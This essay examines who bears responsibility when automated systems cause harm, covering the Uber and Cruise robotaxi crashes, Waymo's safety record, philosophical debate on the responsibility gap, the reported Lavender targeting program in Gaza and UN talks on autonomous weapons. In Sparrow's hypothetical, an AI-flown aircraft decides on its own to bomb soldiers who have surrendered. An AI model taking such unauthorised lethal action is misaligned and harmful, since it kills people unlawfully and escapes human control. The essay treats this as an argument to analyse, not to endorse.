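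With 1.2 seconds left, the car could have avoided Herzberg only by braking harder than Uber allowed the system to brake. The software then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies, so that it could check the hazard or Vasquez could take over. Only after that second did it sound an alarm. It also planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

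The Uber car was 243 feet from Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact, and even within Uber's limits on braking it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet. It only had to determine that something was crossing the road, so there was no dilemma about whose life to save.

Still, Uber had made a moral choice when it set the one-second delay. It worried about false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause a crash behind it. The bank faced the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives with its fraud detector. Uber chose fewer false alarms and relied on a human to handle the emergencies its software missed. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its system was driving. After the crash, Uber told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

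### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, though it does not assign legal blame. She had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

The NTSB also called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk, had supervised its operators poorly and had an inadequate safety culture. Fortune reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

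Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis to hold the company criminally liable. The following year, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide; nobody else faced charges. Investigators said she had been streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and looking at work messages. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

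The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in a moral crumple zone the nearest human, who had limited control over what happened, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the plane. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

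Vasquez fits the description only in part. It was reasonable to blame her, because she had working brakes and her job was largely to watch the road. But the cockpit experiments of the 1990s had shown that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber's safety plan relied on one person to do so at night. There was no responsibility gap, since several parties were at fault, but only Vasquez was prosecuted, though she had the least say in how the system worked.

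### How to compare a robotaxi with a human driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in five areas. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. Both comparisons include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

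To calculate the injury rate for human drivers, Waymo starts with police reports from the same areas and leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. Finally, it raises the rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this last adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

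The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison using data from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and other companies do not publish theirs in a form that allows the same calculation.

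Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. That rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that in January 2025 a human driver in a Tesla caused a crash in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo and killed a 27-year-old. A motorcyclist died in Arizona later that year after hitting a Waymo, and a pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026 after another car struck him first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026),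 Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people, but not yet enough to say the same about deaths.

Some critics think average human driving is too easy a standard for driverless cars, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called it far too low. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a careful driver. But most robotaxi passengers would otherwise travel with an ordinary driver, so a city deciding whether to allow the service has good reason to use that standard.

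### Construction zones and school buses

The crash figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo has had some of its worst trouble. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them.

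Nobody was hurt, so these incidents would not appear in an injury rate even if it covered freeways. They worried the regulator because Waymo had supposedly fixed the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after similar incidents in April and May. Waymo had also recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations under investigation came after the company said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

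Waymo's cars run the same software, so they can all misread the same row of cones, just as banks that rely on the same credit score can all refuse the same applicant. A correction also reaches the whole fleet, but someone has to test that it works before the cars go back on the road.

### Who answers for a car without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. State rules adopted in April 2026 let police cite the company instead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The rules also let the regulator restrict where a fleet may drive, as it did in November.

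Restrictions like these can cost a company far more than a traffic fine. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. No one was in the driver's seat, so there was no safety driver to blame, as there had been with Vasquez. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because Cruise had not been open with regulators about the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

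Britain has gone further in deciding beforehand who is responsible. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in 2027, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. A person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the car's driving, but must take over when the car signals them to. If the signal comes too late, that person could still be blamed for a crash they had little chance of preventing. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for the harm it causes, even if the keeper was not careless, and whether or not a human was driving. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and lets injured people claim without proving that the maker was careless.

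The United States leaves most of this to the states and to juries. In August 2025 a Florida jury considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for his dropped phone. Autopilot only assists a driver, who must keep watching the road. Unlike the prosecutors in Arizona, the jury divided the blame, assigning two thirds to the driver and one third to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

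### What became of the dilemma

In these crashes and recalls, the cars failed to recognise a person, a closed lane or a stopped bus, and the disputes were about who should have prevented those failures. None involved a choice between saving a child and saving a pensioner. The ambitious form of machine ethics, in which a car reasons about whose life matters more, has so far contributed little to making these cars safer.

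The choices about risk that Awad and colleagues mentioned have stayed more relevant. In its June recall notice, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, Waymo partly blamed "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" for its cars' entering construction zones. Engineers have to decide how much weight to give each hazard, and a mistake can unintentionally shift danger from one group of people to another. Waymo publishes no injury-crash figure for freeway repair workers, but on city streets every group it measures seems to have benefited, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

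## Military targeting systems and the responsibility gap

After the crash in Tempe, investigators could find fault with both the safety driver and the company that employed her. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) had already argued that learning machines would sometimes cause harm that was nobody's fault. His examples included lifts and a robot dog, but the argument became best known in a debate about weapons that choose their own targets.

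### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has that control. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down her house is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect an explosion.

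No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. The parents did not know it would gallop, and the manufacturer never programmed it to. The manufacturer also cannot remove all such surprises beforehand, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thought that society would not give up these machines, and that it would be unjust to blame people for actions they could not control.

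Matthias moved too quickly from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody is responsible for it". A company that sells a robot that changes its own gait can foresee that the robot may hit a child, even if the company cannot say when. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. He treated this as a separate matter, but in most everyday cases people would want to know whether the manufacturer was responsible in this way.

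### The robot war crime

The philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the argument harder to answer. He imagined an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would have committed a war crime, but Sparrow argued that here nobody could fairly stand trial:

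1. In a just war, someone must be able to answer for each death. The dead soldier's family are entitled to know who was responsible and why. It is wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.
2. The programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they cannot foresee what it will choose after learning from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
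3. The commander is not to blame, because her orders influenced the machine's choice without determining it. An officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land off target, but shells do not choose targets.
4. The machine is not to blame, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires an offender who can suffer. If a machine could suffer in the right way, we would have to care about its death as we care about a soldier's, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

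Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who can decide whom to shoot but are too young to bear full responsibility for it. The comparison also suggests a reply, since international law makes it a crime to send young children into battle. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of this crime without needing proof that he had controlled each child's choices.

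### Who could answer for the weapon

A commander decides whether to use the weapon, and she can be held responsible for that decision. She is reckless if she knows that it sometimes attacks people who surrender and sends it where soldiers are likely to surrender. She is also reckless if she sends it when nobody knows how it will behave. The difficult case is when a careful commander properly uses a well-tested weapon and it does something no test suggested. Sparrow is right that punishing her in that case would be unfair.

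But he also accepted that wars involve accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. This weakens his argument, because once a weapon has killed several prisoners, the next commander to use it knows the risk. A responsibility gap therefore seems most likely the first few times a new kind of failure occurs.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agreed with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They proposed that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they called a "blank check". Britain's law on driverless cars similarly has companies accept responsibility in advance. This works well for compensation, since a government can promise to pay for damage it could not foresee, but less well for prison sentences. A general who accepted responsibility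 might go to prison for a killing she neither wanted nor expected, and her consent makes that only somewhat fairer. The risk would probably lead her to ask for more tests before she agreed, however.

Responsibility can also be shared among the engineers who tested the weapon, the officials who bought it and the officers who used it, and each may blame the others. After Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, the government paid compensation, but few individuals faced serious consequences.

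Other philosophers reject Sparrow's premises. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that punishing a machine makes no sense, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. The simplest reply for current weapons is that a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has not chosen anything in Sparrow's sense. Sparrow himself thought the weapons of 2007 were morally like artillery.

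Responsibility gaps also occur when human soldiers make the decisions. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military blamed a series of human and technical errors, disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. We should therefore compare autonomous weapons with real armies, in which courts convict few people for unlawful killings, though this does not excuse adding more gaps.

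### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, based his case for autonomous weapons on that comparison. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A soldier who is unsure whether a man is armed may shoot first to save his own life, while a robot can wait because nobody dies if it is destroyed. A robot also has no fear, anger or wish for revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

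Arkin designed a program he called an ethical governor, which would block any attack unless the mission's rules required it and no law of war forbade it. Another part of the design made an operator accept responsibility before the mission began.

Like the software in Uber's test car, the governor can apply its rules only to what it has recognised, and the distinctions are harder to make in war than on a road. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* gives the example of telling a fighter with a bazooka from a civilian with a broom. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody has a formula for weighing the two. A robot that obeys every rule it is given will also obey murderous rules from a government, whereas a soldier might refuse.

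Arkin's case is strongest where few civilians could be mistaken for targets, as with submarines at sea. Even Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thought the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had admitted. But he also argued that using these machines fails to respect the people they kill, however accurate they are.

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic made a related argument in 2021, that robots "cannot understand the inherent worth of human life". Like Weizenbaum's argument about judges, this one would still apply however much the technology improved. But cruise missiles don't understand the worth of human life either, and *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow that uses his title, argues that there is no real moral difference in this respect between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept.

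A defender of the dignity objection could answer that somebody chose the missile's target, while nobody chooses the particular man a drone kills because he fits a profile. That seems to be a difference, but it is not clear that it outweighs saving lives. A villager offered either a frightened platoon or a robot that killed half as many civilians would have good reason to choose the robot. Arkin, however, offered a design, not evidence from a war. The dignity objection also applies to a person who approves a strike knowing little more than that the target fits a profile.

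### Lavender

Israeli intelligence officers said they did this in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, described a program that marked people as suspected militants after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The report relies mainly on six anonymous officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems.

According to these officers, Lavender used mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be an active militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned what known militants had in common and looked for the same features in everyone else. A 2021 book, which Abraham attributes to the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features such a program could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with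 a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) explains why this method is prone to mistakes. The program has examples of suspected militants, but the rest of its data covers people whose status nobody has confirmed, so it may pick out someone for common, innocent behaviour. The officers said Lavender had wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had been given a militant's old phone. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers.

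About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on Lavender's results without examining the intelligence behind them. For suspected junior militants, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this took him about 20 seconds per target. Other software, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, so that the air force could bomb it.

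| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Israeli intelligence had a program that rated people by their likeness to known militants | A 2023 lecture by an Israeli intelligence commander, and the anonymous officers |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers; the military denies that such a kill list exists |
| About 10% of them were not militants | Anonymous officers, describing an internal check |
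| Checks took about 20 seconds | Anonymous testimony, including B.'s; the military says its rules require an independent examination |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two anonymous officers; the military says it assesses each strike individually |

If the first four claims are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were marked by mistake, though not everyone on the list was attacked. One officer could have checked the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The check would have missed most of the errors because, according to B., they usually happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

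The real error rate may have been higher than 10%. Affiliation with Hamas is a poor proxy for fighting, since Hamas also ran Gaza's civil government. The error rate also depended on the score threshold for choosing targets. B. said that when officers ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower scores, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

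That part of the denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the head of the signals intelligence unit's AI centre described using machine learning to find "new terrorists", though he said that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, but it could not establish when or where the military had used such tools in Gaza. The rest of the denial mostly concerns what the rules required, while the officers were describing what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

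B. defended the program in terms close to Arkin's. He trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He may be right that a grieving soldier would have chosen worse, but nobody has published a comparison. Arkin, however, wanted an unemotional machine to enforce strict rules. If the officers' account is accurate, the rules people had set were loose, and the program helped apply them to tens of thousands of targets, far more than analysts could have investigated.

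The Conversation's *Gaza war* points out that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people still ordered the strikes. Nor does it leave the kind of responsibility gap Sparrow described, since people chose the threshold, dropped the fuller checks and decided how many civilians the army could kill. But many people each did a little. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because attacks had slowed. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels". If a court tried only officers like him, it would be using them as a moral crumple zone.

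### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US government, its customer, have also disagreed over who controls a military AI system. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security.

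Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

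The government has a reasonable point. An army cannot depend on software that a company might change or withdraw during a war, and voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. But the company knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and a government that wants a contract without limits is asking the public to trust it to limit itself. The two uses that Anthropic objected to are connected, because a program can score a whole population only if someone has collected data on those people.

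Matthias argues that a manufacturer that states what its machine cannot safely do passes responsibility to anyone who ignores the warning. If the Pentagon insists on deciding alone how to use a model, it will find it hard to blame the supplier for the results.

### Promises and talks

In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with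 AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Even if both governments meant it, a human review as short as B.'s 20 seconds could count as being "involved".

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have not produced any rules. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after negotiating all night in Geneva, the convention's 128 members agreed to "elaborate" an accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so any one opponent could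 block such a treaty.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for treaty negotiations. These states could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one.

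Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that existing law is enough. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, whatever the weapon. But it does not specify how well a commander must understand an autonomous weapon before she uses it, and without such a standard she can more easily say that she did not know what the weapon would do.

### What human control would have to include

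The negotiators' draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An earlier version also required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected to the removal of this wording. The objection was right because these properties would make it possible to hold someone responsible for a death.

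People can control a weapon without approving every shot. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, but their commander can still decide where and for how long to switch them on, restrict them to objects that move like missiles, learn from tests how they fail, and turn them off. She then knows what she is authorising. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that users of autonomous weapons will often not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. An officer who releases drones over a city for a week to look for armed men does not know these things. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

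Control requires more when a program proposes a particular person as a target. The reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the score, enough time to study it, and the freedom to refuse without pressure from superiors who want more targets. The army also has to record who set the threshold and who approved each strike, and let an investigator from outside the chain of command see those records. Otherwise nobody can establish who is responsible, even if someone is in principle.

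Armies could narrow Matthias's responsibility gap further by not letting a weapon learn after its final tests, so that the machine they use is the one they tested. If the weapon still behaved unexpectedly, a state could explain what happened and compensate the victims' families without convicting anyone. The families would have no culprit, as is also the case in many accidents where a human fired the weapon.

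Sparrow doubted that armies would keep people in control for long. People are slow, an enemy can jam the radio link to a weapon, and once one army stops requiring human approval, its rivals have a strong reason to follow. In Ukraine, some drones already steer themselves for the last part of an attack, after an operator has picked the target, so that jamming cannot stop them. A treaty requiring only that a person choose the target would allow these drones. One requiring that a person be able to call off the attack until the end would ban them, and a country whose army depended on them would be unlikely to sign.
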